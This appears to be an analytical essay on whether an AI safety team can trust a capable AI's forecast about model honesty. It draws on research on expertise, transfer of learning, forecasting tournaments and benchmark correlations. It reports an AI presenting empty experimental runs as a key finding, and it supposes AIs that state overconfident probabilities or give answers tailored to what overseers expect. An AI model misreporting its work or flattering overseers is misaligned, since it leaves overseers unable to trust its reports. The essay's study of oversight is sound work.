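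Dorst and colleagues define deference as preferring that decisions be made with the expert's probabilities rather than your own. For a source you defer to on everything, they prove that this preference is equivalent to Total Trust and to expecting the source's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure. Real deference usually covers only some questions, as when you trust a forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. For this limited deference, they have proved the link between Total Trust and expected accuracy, and they conjecture that the link between Total Trust and decisions also holds.

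Premise 4 requires only that the AI be more accurate than the team, and a more accurate AI can still give probabilities that are dangerous to use. Suppose the AI attaches 97% confidence to every answer it gives about training changes but is right 74% of the time, compared with the team's 70%. A company that goes ahead whenever the AI is at least 95% sure would go ahead every time the AI says "harmless", even though about a quarter of the AI's answers are wrong. The team could reasonably adopt this AI's answers while ignoring its confidence. Good calibration on proofs and programs would not rule out this problem, because nobody has compared the AI's stated confidence with results in the new domain.

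### How a novice can recognize an expert

The overseer needs a basis for the 0.6 in the calculation, and finding one is a version of an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders how someone who is not a doctor could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one supposed expert over another, and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each one gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

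A track record is the obvious evidence to look for, but the team doesn't have one in a new domain. It still has some evidence about bias, because it knows roughly what behavior the AI's developers rewarded and can ask whether that included reassuring answers. But finding out what an AI is aiming at is harder than finding out who pays a human consultant.

Benchmark scores are the AI's nearest equivalent to credentials. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, in which established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and facts those authorities consider fundamental. That works for mathematics, but nobody has yet shown that they can forecast a model's honesty over a year of work, so nobody is qualified to certify that the AI can.

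Agreement among AI systems is easy to get and easy to overrate. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so counting them adds no evidence. A hundred copies of one model are much like those followers. In the first row of the table, the AI has a 55% chance of being right against the team. If a second, equally accurate AI agreed with it, that chance would rise to 78%, provided the two AIs' successes and failures were unrelated. If the second AI were a copy that always gave the same answer, the chance would stay at 55%. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general. Different models from different companies fall somewhere between followers and independent experts, and the team would have to estimate where.

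That leaves the AI's arguments, which Goldman says a novice can learn from in two ways. A novice who can check the premises and see that they support the conclusion has a direct justification for believing it. A team that could do this would no longer be deferring. More often, only a specialist can tell whether the premises are true. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are poor signs of expertise even in people, since witnesses can be coached. They are worse signs in a language model, because it answers quickly and smoothly whether or not it is reliable on the subject.

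The team isn't a complete novice, however. Goldman contrasts the novice with scientists who judge a colleague partly by how far the colleague's opinions match their own, which Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. The team could put a hundred unchecked yes-or-no questions to the AI and count how often it agrees with them. An AI that is right 90% of the time should agree with a team that is right 70% of the time on about 66 of the questions, while a coin flip would agree on about 50. The team can observe this difference without knowing any of the correct answers. But the test again depends on independent errors, because an AI that had learned to give the answers the team expected would agree even more often than the accurate one.

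When an expert has no track record on a kind of question, the essay *Evaluating expertise* recommends examining how the expert reaches answers and whether the features that made them accurate before are present in the new case. The team could read the AI's reasoning about the training change and look for the habits that made its proofs and programs good, such as testing its own assumptions. How much they would learn from this depends on whether those habits also produce accurate forecasts, or whether forecasting takes knowledge and practice that the AI never had.

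## How well human expertise carries over to new fields

Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether skill at one kind of task helps people with another. Their results, and the records of experts and forecasters who worked outside their own subjects, offer a way to test premise 2 on people. At least one famous chemist gave very bad advice about cancer, and a safety team that asks a brilliant mathematical AI about honesty is in roughly the position of someone who asks a famous chemist about the disease.

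### Nobel laureates outside their fields

Enough winners of science Nobels have gone on to hold bizarre beliefs that people joke about a "Nobel disease". Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues collected examples in *Nobelists Gone Wild*, using criteria they admit are fuzzy. The belief had to be logically impossible or highly implausible given scientific knowledge, virtually all experts had to reject it, and the evidence for it had to be mostly anecdotal or uncorroborated. They looked for laureates who held such a belief with considerable conviction for much of their careers.

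Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on the chemical bond. In the 1940s he had controlled a kidney disease with a strict diet and vitamin supplements, and he credited the supplements. In the 1970s he and the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron gave 100 patients with advanced cancer 10,000 milligrams of vitamin C a day, when the recommended allowance was 60. They compared these patients with 1,000 others from the same hospital and reported that the treated patients survived three to four times as long.

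But Cameron and Pauling had not matched the two groups by age, stage of cancer or general condition. If the treated patients were healthier to begin with, they would have lived longer even without the vitamin. The Mayo Clinic later ran three double-blind trials and found no benefit. Pauling dismissed the results and kept promoting vitamin C. His work in chemistry had probably given him little practice at matching groups for comparison, since two samples of a pure compound do not differ in age or stage of disease.

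Lilienfeld and colleagues warn that case studies like this are only "existence proofs", which show that something can happen. Nobody knows whether laureates are more prone to strange beliefs than other scientists. In a short Swedish article, *Nobelprissjukan* (Folkvett, 2020), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson counted 16 cases among just over 600 science laureates, or 2.7%, which he thought was not especially high given how common such ideas are in society at large. His count came from a magazine article by the same four psychologists, which had eight full cases and eight brief ones. Their book chapter has seven full cases and 14 more names in a table, which makes 21, or about 3.5%.

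Neither percentage measures the risk of believing a laureate on an unfamiliar subject. Measuring that would require counting the laureates who made confident claims outside their fields and finding how many were wrong. The 600 also include laureates who made no such claims, such as a chemist who talked only about chemistry. If only 100 of the 600 had taken a strong position on a distant subject, 21 failures would be a rate of about one in five.

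The list of failures is itself flawed because it includes two laureates who stayed in or near their own fields. Egas Moniz is on it for promoting the lobotomy, which is what he won the prize for. Louis Ignarro won for discoveries about nitric oxide and then endorsed a supplement that supposedly makes the body produce more of it. The supplement's maker had paid him at least $15 million by 2012. The list also leaves out successful moves, though Lilienfeld and colleagues mention in passing that Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, won the economics prize.

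Some experts would do worse in a new field even if their ability carried over perfectly. Donald Glaser won the Nobel Prize in Physics for inventing the bubble chamber and later turned to psychology, where he was much less successful. Lilienfeld and colleagues attribute this partly to regression to the mean. A prize usually marks a scientist's best work, which takes luck as well as ability, so the next project tends to go worse even if the scientist stays in the same field. Similarly, an AI that a company chose because it came top of a benchmark will tend to do worse on the next test, even in the same domain.

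Still, Pauling's case refutes the idea that great ability in one field guarantees good judgment in others. Lilienfeld and colleagues think part of the explanation is that intelligence tests measure how well people reason when they try their hardest, while most errors come from how they ordinarily reason. General intelligence is largely uncorrelated with many common biases, such as confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. A very clever person may be able to find the flaws in an idea but never look for them, especially when sure of being right. This is as much a failure of premise 3 as of premise 2 in the argument for deferring, because the person had the ability and did not apply it.

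### Epistemic trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses Pauling as an example of a much wider problem. Epistemic trespassers are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack the evidence, the skills to evaluate it, or both.

People often trespass without noticing, because many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. For example, researchers studying what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and an expert in one of these may not realize how much the others matter. Answering the safety team's question similarly takes knowledge of training, of how to measure honesty, and of the situations the next model will encounter during a year of work. The AI's programming record is evidence, at most, of its knowledge of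 training.

Experts who realize that they are trespassing should become less confident, Ballantyne argues, unless they have a defense. He considers three:

- the other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the question, as he believes of astrology;
- the expert's own field has already settled the question;
- the expert's skills transfer to the other field.

"Epistemic Trespassing", by Nathan Ballantyne, examines how experts might defend making judgments outside their own field. He thinks they can seldom rely on any of these defenses. They might claim that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but it usually takes some knowledge of a field to tell. They might also claim that one field's evidence settles the question, but if it did, the experts would probably have stopped arguing by now.

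Ballantyne expects to hear the appeal to transferable skills most often, and it is close to premise 2. His first objection is that trespassers have no track record in the new field. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz claims to play bebop like Oscar Peterson, we should ask to hear it. His second is that general methods need particular knowledge. "Consider alternative explanations" is good advice, but someone who knows little about cancer trials won't think of the alternative that matters. Ballantyne accepts that skills can transfer when the expert has reason to believe that the two fields share a deep structure. Even then, the expert needs the other field's evidence.

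Outsiders can still investigate other fields. Ballantyne objects to their drawing confident conclusions, and he suggests they test their conclusions on a colleague from the other field. A mathematician with a theory about cancer can ask an oncologist, but the safety team has no such colleague.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but that they also need a sense of whose opinions to take seriously and when to be cautious about dissenting. People develop this sense, which Levy and Varley call a sense of the guardrails, by working in a field for a long time. Levy and Varley say it is largely know-how, which trespassers almost always lack. Pauling seems to have lacked it when he brushed aside three trials.

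In *Epistemic neighbors*, Watson (2022) objects more fundamentally that Ballantyne treats everyone who crosses a boundary between fields as a suspect. He describes a hematologist in charge of a patient for whom an oncologist advises a bone marrow transplant. The patient can't get the nutrition a transplant requires, so the hematologist chooses another plan. The decision affects the patient's cancer, but the hematologist has not pretended to be an oncologist. Watson considers the boundaries between fields only rough indicators of who is competent at what.

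An AI's skill can be relevant outside the field where it was demonstrated. If the AI noticed a bug in the honesty tests that made every model look truthful, the team should listen, because the AI has shown it can find bugs. But finding bugs doesn't show that it can predict how a model will behave once the tests are fixed.

Outsiders may also do valuable work that a strict rule against working outside one's field would prevent. *Become a better you* (2021) compares scientists' early and late publications and finds that the further they moved from their original research, the more likely their citations were to rise. Some may have moved to fashionable fields where everyone gets more citations, but the correlation stayed strong in every case the paper examines. By contrast, *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants who switch disciplines for a PhD are at a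 disadvantage in admissions, and that those who enroll are less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact.

Both findings can be right. Established scientists choose when to move, and many probably wait until they have something to contribute. The admissions penalty also partly reflects evaluators' beliefs about outsiders, since a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three quarters of it.

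Neither study measures how likely an outsider's answer is to be true. An outsider with ten ideas, one of them brilliant, is very useful to a field that can test all ten, but the safety team has only one answer and can't test it in time.

### Experiments on transfer of learning

Experiments allow a cleaner comparison than careers do, because the researcher decides who learns what. In a 1941 experiment that Ballantyne describes, boys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at an underwater target. Water bends light, so the target was not where it seemed to be. One group had first learned how this works. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, that group needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did.

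Psychologists call this near transfer, because the gun, the place and the purpose all stayed the same. In far transfer, people apply what they learned to a very different situation, such as from astrophysics to the philosophy of mind. The two differ in degree, and earlier learning tends to help less the more the new situation differs from the old one.

In a 1991 study, Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high school students fragmentary and inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington and asked them to explain what had happened. Specialists in American history did best. Historians of other places and periods did worse than the specialists but better than the students, because they asked who had written each document and why. This gives some support to premise 2, which compares the AI only with the overseer. But the safety team knows more about its subject than the students knew about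 theirs, so it is harder for the AI to outperform.

Other experiments found that people fail to use what they know, perhaps because they don't realize that it applies to a new problem. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. Another study used two problems with the same underlying structure, one about destroying a tumor with rays without harming the tissue around it and the other about warfare. People who had solved one failed to solve the other.

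People can also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. Researchers asked middle school students how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. About three quarters gave a number. One boy who answered 36 said this was the kind of thing you do in problems like that. An AI that has mostly practised on questions with definite answers could similarly misjudge what honesty requires and give a precise forecast when the evidence doesn't support one.

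General methods of reasoning do sometimes carry over. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite studies in which people learned that larger samples give more stable estimates and then applied this to many kinds of everyday problems. Teaching people to "consider the opposite" also seems to reduce confirmation bias somewhat across different tasks.

The evidence for broad benefits from training is much weaker. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined studies of whether chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory exercises improve children's other abilities. The average effects were small to moderate, and smaller in better-designed experiments, such as those that gave the comparison group some other activity. *Cognitive Training* pools 14 meta-analyses with almost 22,000 participants. Near transfer, meaning improvement on tasks similar to the training, remains after controlling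 for placebo effects. Far transfer, meaning improvement on dissimilar tasks, is negligible to begin with and disappears once the analysis also corrects for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

These experiments test whether learning one thing makes you better at another. An overseer only needs to know whether being good at one thing is a sign of being good at another, so the findings do not refute premise 2. Sala and Gobet note that chess masters are, on average, more intelligent than the general population, even though chess lessons do not seem to make children more intelligent. It would therefore be sensible to bet on a chess master over another stranger to solve an unfamiliar logic puzzle.

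That bet works because people who get very good at chess tend to be quick at other things too. The same inference would be badly wrong for a chess program, which can beat every master but can't do anything else. Premise 2 therefore needs evidence that an AI's abilities occur together, and studies of human training can't show whether they do.

### How forecasters are scored

A forecast is what the safety team wants from its AI, and forecasting is where human generalists have done best. Most of the research uses the Brier score. For each question, you take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result:

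> Brier score = (f − x)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score rewards people for stating what they believe. If you think an event has a 70% chance and say so, your expected score is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). If you say 90% instead, your expected score worsens to 0.25, and if you say 100%, it worsens to 0.30.

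A low score may just mean the questions were easy. Suppose 12 of 100 countries will acquire nuclear weapons. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives every country a 0% chance will average 0.12, which looks much better than 0.25. Researchers therefore compare forecasters who answered the same questions and check whether they beat simple rules, such as always predicting no change.

### Specialists and generalists

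In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts specialists made inside and outside their own domains. According to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, the specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. On questions about changes of leader, changes of policy or the economy, they also had trouble beating a rule that simply extrapolated past frequencies. The book did not show that experts were no better than chance, though reviewers often exaggerated how badly they had done.

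The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had academics predict the results of a behavioral experiment. They found that neither academic rank nor field made the predictions more accurate.

People lost little by leaving their own subject, which appears to support premise 2. But outsiders can match specialists either because the outsiders are good or because the specialists are poor. An AI that equalled the best human forecasters of leadership changes might still predict them barely better than a simple rule.

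Tetlock and colleagues later scored some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The table gives average Brier scores and splits each into calibration and refinement, with lower being better for both. Calibration measures the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened. Refinement measures how well the forecaster separated the events that happened from those that didn't.

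| Questions | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.054 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.094 |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.090 |

Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at forecasting nuclear weapons developments, but there was no significant difference between the groups on borders. As the forecast period lengthened, forecasts about borders also deteriorated about two and a half times as fast as those about nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that a weapons program leaves traces, such as reactors and enriched uranium, that a specialist knows how to interpret, while borders may depend more on wars and political collapses that nobody foresees.

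Nearly all of the specialists' advantage was in refinement, meaning they were better at telling which countries to worry about. The other forecasters were almost as well calibrated, so events they gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. An AI in a new domain could also be well calibrated but poor at telling cases apart. If one training change in ten makes a model less honest, an AI that gives every change a 10% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help overseers decide which changes to reject.

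The samples were small: the 1988 exercise had 13 forecasters, including four proliferation specialists, and the 1997 exercise had 34, including 11 specialists. Only three countries on the list changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired nuclear weapons, but disappeared when they instead assumed that a nuclear war had occurred.

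### The claim that amateurs beat intelligence analysts

The most famous evidence for generalists comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began about 2010. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, called the top 2% of its volunteers each year "superforecasters". A leak to a *Washington Post* columnist then started the story that the best amateurs had beaten professional intelligence analysts, who have access to classified information, by 30%.

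*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb, examined the study behind the claim that amateurs forecast better than analysts. The study had combined each group's forecasts in a different way. The analysts used a prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. The amateurs' figure came from the best of many statistical methods, which gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast toward 0% or 100%. When the amateurs also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the amateurs' forecasts did notably worse. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin put the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

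One reader of the first review also pointed out that the winning method had pooled thousands of ordinary volunteers with a few dozen superforecasters. The company Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no group made up of superforecasters alone, and Leech and Yagudin said they knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market. Another reader asked whether the analysts were specialists in what they were predicting. An expert on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the ruble, in which case both sides were forecasting outside their expertise.

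Leech and Yagudin found few studies that compare top forecasters with domain experts, and most were weak. The best study found that forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. In a project with 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. So forecasting skill carries over between subjects to some extent, and knowing the subject still helps.

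Generalists also do badly when they lack the evidence. US intelligence called the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger comparison began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to make forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own domains. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a rule that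 assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends.

The two groups tied overall but differed on AI. Both expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Those two forecasts would earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, so the experts' knowledge helped, but their forecast was still poor. Forecasters used to slow-moving events may have carried over the habit of expecting little change.

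In the tournament, the correlations between people's forecasting accuracy over three years and their beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100 were also all close to zero. Good short-run forecasters were on both sides of the disagreement about long-run risk, so you can't settle it by asking which side did better in the short run. This doesn't mean that the accurate forecasters will turn out to be wrong about 2100, or that they will do no better than the others.

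### How an AI differs from a laureate or a forecaster

People carry ability into a new field most reliably when the new problems work like the old ones and people recognize the similarity, as the boys with the BB guns did. It helps if they can get the new field's evidence and find out quickly when they are wrong. They may also match specialists in fields where specialists can predict little, but that is little reason to rely on them.

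The honesty forecast meets these conditions poorly, because feedback is slow and nobody knows whether predicting a model's behavior has much in common with proving theorems. There are no established specialists in this area, so the AI may well be as good at it as anyone, but its forecasts may still be poor.

An AI is not a person, however, and some of the differences make it a better prospect than Pauling:

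- It has probably read more of the new field's literature than any human newcomer, so where the evidence is in print, it may not lack the evidence that Ballantyne's trespassers lack.
- Its record may cover thousands of tasks, while a laureate's fame may rest on a single discovery. Luck explains less of a long record.
- It has no prize to live up to and no outside income to protect. Vitamin manufacturers, according to Ballantyne, bankrolled Pauling's campaign. The team can also put its question to a fresh copy of the AI that has never taken a position on it.
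- The team can try it on hundreds of questions from nearby fields first, at little cost.

Other differences count against it:

- We have long experience of which human abilities go together and very little of which AI abilities do.
- Superforecasters earned the name by making forecasts and seeing which came true. An AI that has proved theorems has no such record. Some AI systems do forecast well, and Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports as much in its title, but accuracy varies widely by subject, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) found.
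- An AI has not spent years working in the field, so it may lack the know-how that Levy and Varley describe. Reading will supply only the part that people have written down.

The advantages mostly remove reasons why clever people go wrong, such as vanity, money and not having read the literature. They don't supply the proliferation specialists' knowledge of which cases were likely to turn out differently from the rest. To learn which training changes are likely to turn out differently, a person or an AI would need to see how honest the resulting models were in a good number of cases.

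## How well AI ability carries over to untested work

Nobody has a long record of past training changes and how honest each resulting model was, so the safety team has to rely on less direct evidence about its AI, mostly benchmark scores. These scores can show whether models that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others, which is the evidence required to support premise 2, but they can't show that the AI predicts honesty well.

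### The general factor in benchmark scores

AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 0 would mean that two benchmarks' rankings of the models were unrelated and 1 would mean that they were identical. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

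To extract a general factor, researchers first rescale each benchmark's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores are widely spread. They then find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. If every benchmark contributes to it in the same direction, it is a reasonable measure of general capability.

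The component's share of all the variation depends mainly on how strongly the columns correlate. If there are n columns and every pair correlates at r, the share is

> (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores across twelve AI benchmarks, which had an average correlation of 0.79. That share would be 8% if the benchmarks were unrelated and 81% if every pair correlated at 0.79. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 96 configurations, some of which were the same model on different settings.

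Three other studies also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used the same leaderboard. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores from technical reports and outside evaluations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes the third, a larger 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation on the main factor |
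|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

According to Krakauer, the corresponding figure in people is typically 40–60%. So a single number describes the differences between AI models better than those between people, but it still leaves out between a tenth and a third of the variation among models.

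Part of the remainder is noise. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, warn that leaderboard scores contain substantial noise. Another part is real, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names the main leftover pattern after Anthropic's Claude models. Performance also differs between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* points out that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overtook Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index, by 166 to 164, it was still behind on software engineering, by 164 to 167.

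Krakauer argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance in scores fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. But the groups had only eight and four models, and Krakauer calls such results provisional. Zhu's newer and larger sample shows no such drop, though on different benchmarks.

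It matters more why the scores rise together. Release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor, because later models tend to have newer data and better training methods. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. (With so few models, the true fall could be zero or twice as large.)

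Krakauer adds that companies design each model to improve on the last and optimize for known benchmarks, which nobody does with the people who take intelligence tests. If one underlying skill drives all the scores, it should also help with untested tasks. But the scores may instead rise together because companies worked on everything they could measure, in which case performance on unmeasured tasks may have improved less. Correlations between benchmarks can't show which explanation is right, because they cover only tasks that somebody measured.

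### What an index score predicts

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model whose capability rose from 140 to 150 would go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

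Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from the scores and gives a 90% interval for each model's capability. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The safety team can't simply apply the formula to untested work, because D and α for a benchmark come from answers that somebody has already checked. Suppose the team's AI has a capability of 170 and questions about honesty have a slope (α) of 0.1. The AI should score 88% if the questions' difficulty (D) is 150, but only 12% if it is 190. Without knowing the difficulty, even knowing the AI's exact capability would not help the team predict which score it will get.

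A more modest use of the index is to predict how the AI will compare with other models. Suppose that the index correlates 0.7 with scores in a new domain, and that the AI is 2 standard deviations above the average model on the index. Its expected position in the new domain is

> 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above average

and the spread around that expectation is

> √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.7 standard deviations

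If scores follow a bell curve, the AI has a 95% chance of scoring between 0 and 2.8, anywhere from ordinary to outstanding. The index explains 49% of the variation in the new domain (0.7²). Two models with the same index score would differ by an average of 0.8 standard deviations in the new domain. A model that led another by one standard deviation on the index would still do worse in the new domain about one time in four.

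A correlation of 0.7 is close to what Epoch AI found between categories. Zhu ran a more demanding test, hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the rest. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the other eleven explained 77% of the variation, a correlation of almost 0.9. Separating the eleven into three factors raised this only to 81%. But the eleven included the other three work benchmarks. Zhu did not try hiding all four at once, which would have been closer to the team's position, because the team has no checked answers from any task like a year-long honesty forecast.

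These correlations also overstate how useful the index is for choosing among current models. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with results spanning a long period correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. If the standard deviation of current models' index scores is only 30% of that in the original sample, and the variation in task scores that the index doesn't explain stays the same, a correlation of 0.7 falls to about 0.28.

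A bigger problem is that premise 2 compares the AI with the overseer, while the correlation only shows how AIs compare with each other. Suppose the average model gets 40% of the questions in the new domain right, with a standard deviation of 8 points. An AI 1.4 standard deviations above average should get about 51%, which would make it one of the best models in the field but far worse than a team that gets 70%. If the average were 75% with the same standard deviation, the AI should get about 86% and beat the team. The correlation and the ranking are identical in both cases, so comparing the AI with the team requires giving people and models the same questions.

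### New results in mathematics, computer science and physics

The most impressive evidence for premise 2 is the range of subjects in which AI systems produced new results in 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in number theory. An OpenAI system proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version while the 1,147-page written proof was unreleased. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work.

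*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refutes two long-standing assumptions in theoretical computer science about how fast certain basic problems can be solved. An internal Anthropic model found the argument behind the paper. OpenAI solved what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization.

Very few people have contributed at this level to more than one of these subjects, so AI ability carries over between some subjects where human expertise rarely does. But these are all mathematical results that people can check, and proofs are among the easiest tasks for AI companies to train on. Companies also chose which attempts to announce, and nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the systems tried and failed to solve.

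*TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra and colleagues, tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The answers were unpublished, so the model could not have memorized them. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. A score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a long-run success rate from about 90% to nearly 100%.

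Several of the model's answers were initially marked wrong, but when the researchers checked again, they found the errors in the human solutions. An overseer who had assumed those solutions were correct would have underestimated the AI in the very cases where it was most useful. The safety team could make the same mistake if they judged the AI by how often the AI agreed with them.

This doesn't mean the team should assume it is wrong whenever it disagrees with the model. The physicists could settle each disagreement by checking a well-defined calculation line by line, but a disagreement about next year's honesty can't be settled until next year. Rechecking only the answers that differ from the key also misses any mistake that the model shares with the person who wrote the key.

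Games provide some evidence from outside mathematics. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts it in unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says there that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and calls it a step change in exploring and solving new environments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. However, a player in an unfamiliar game soon sees what its last move did and can try something else.

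### Open-ended work

Epoch AI tested models on the jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Six models attempted 11 tasks, and graders marked the results by hand against the standard for human employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

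The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. In one failure, in AI research, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those empty runs as a key finding about what those models could do. If a safety team asked the same AI about a training change, its report could contain a similar flaw even if all the code worked.

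Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so asking them to assess themselves would not have revealed these weaknesses.

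Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the capabilities index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on tasks from Epoch AI's work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. This gap is unsurprising because a general factor leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained. Some of the gap may also be due to luck, since there were so few tasks.

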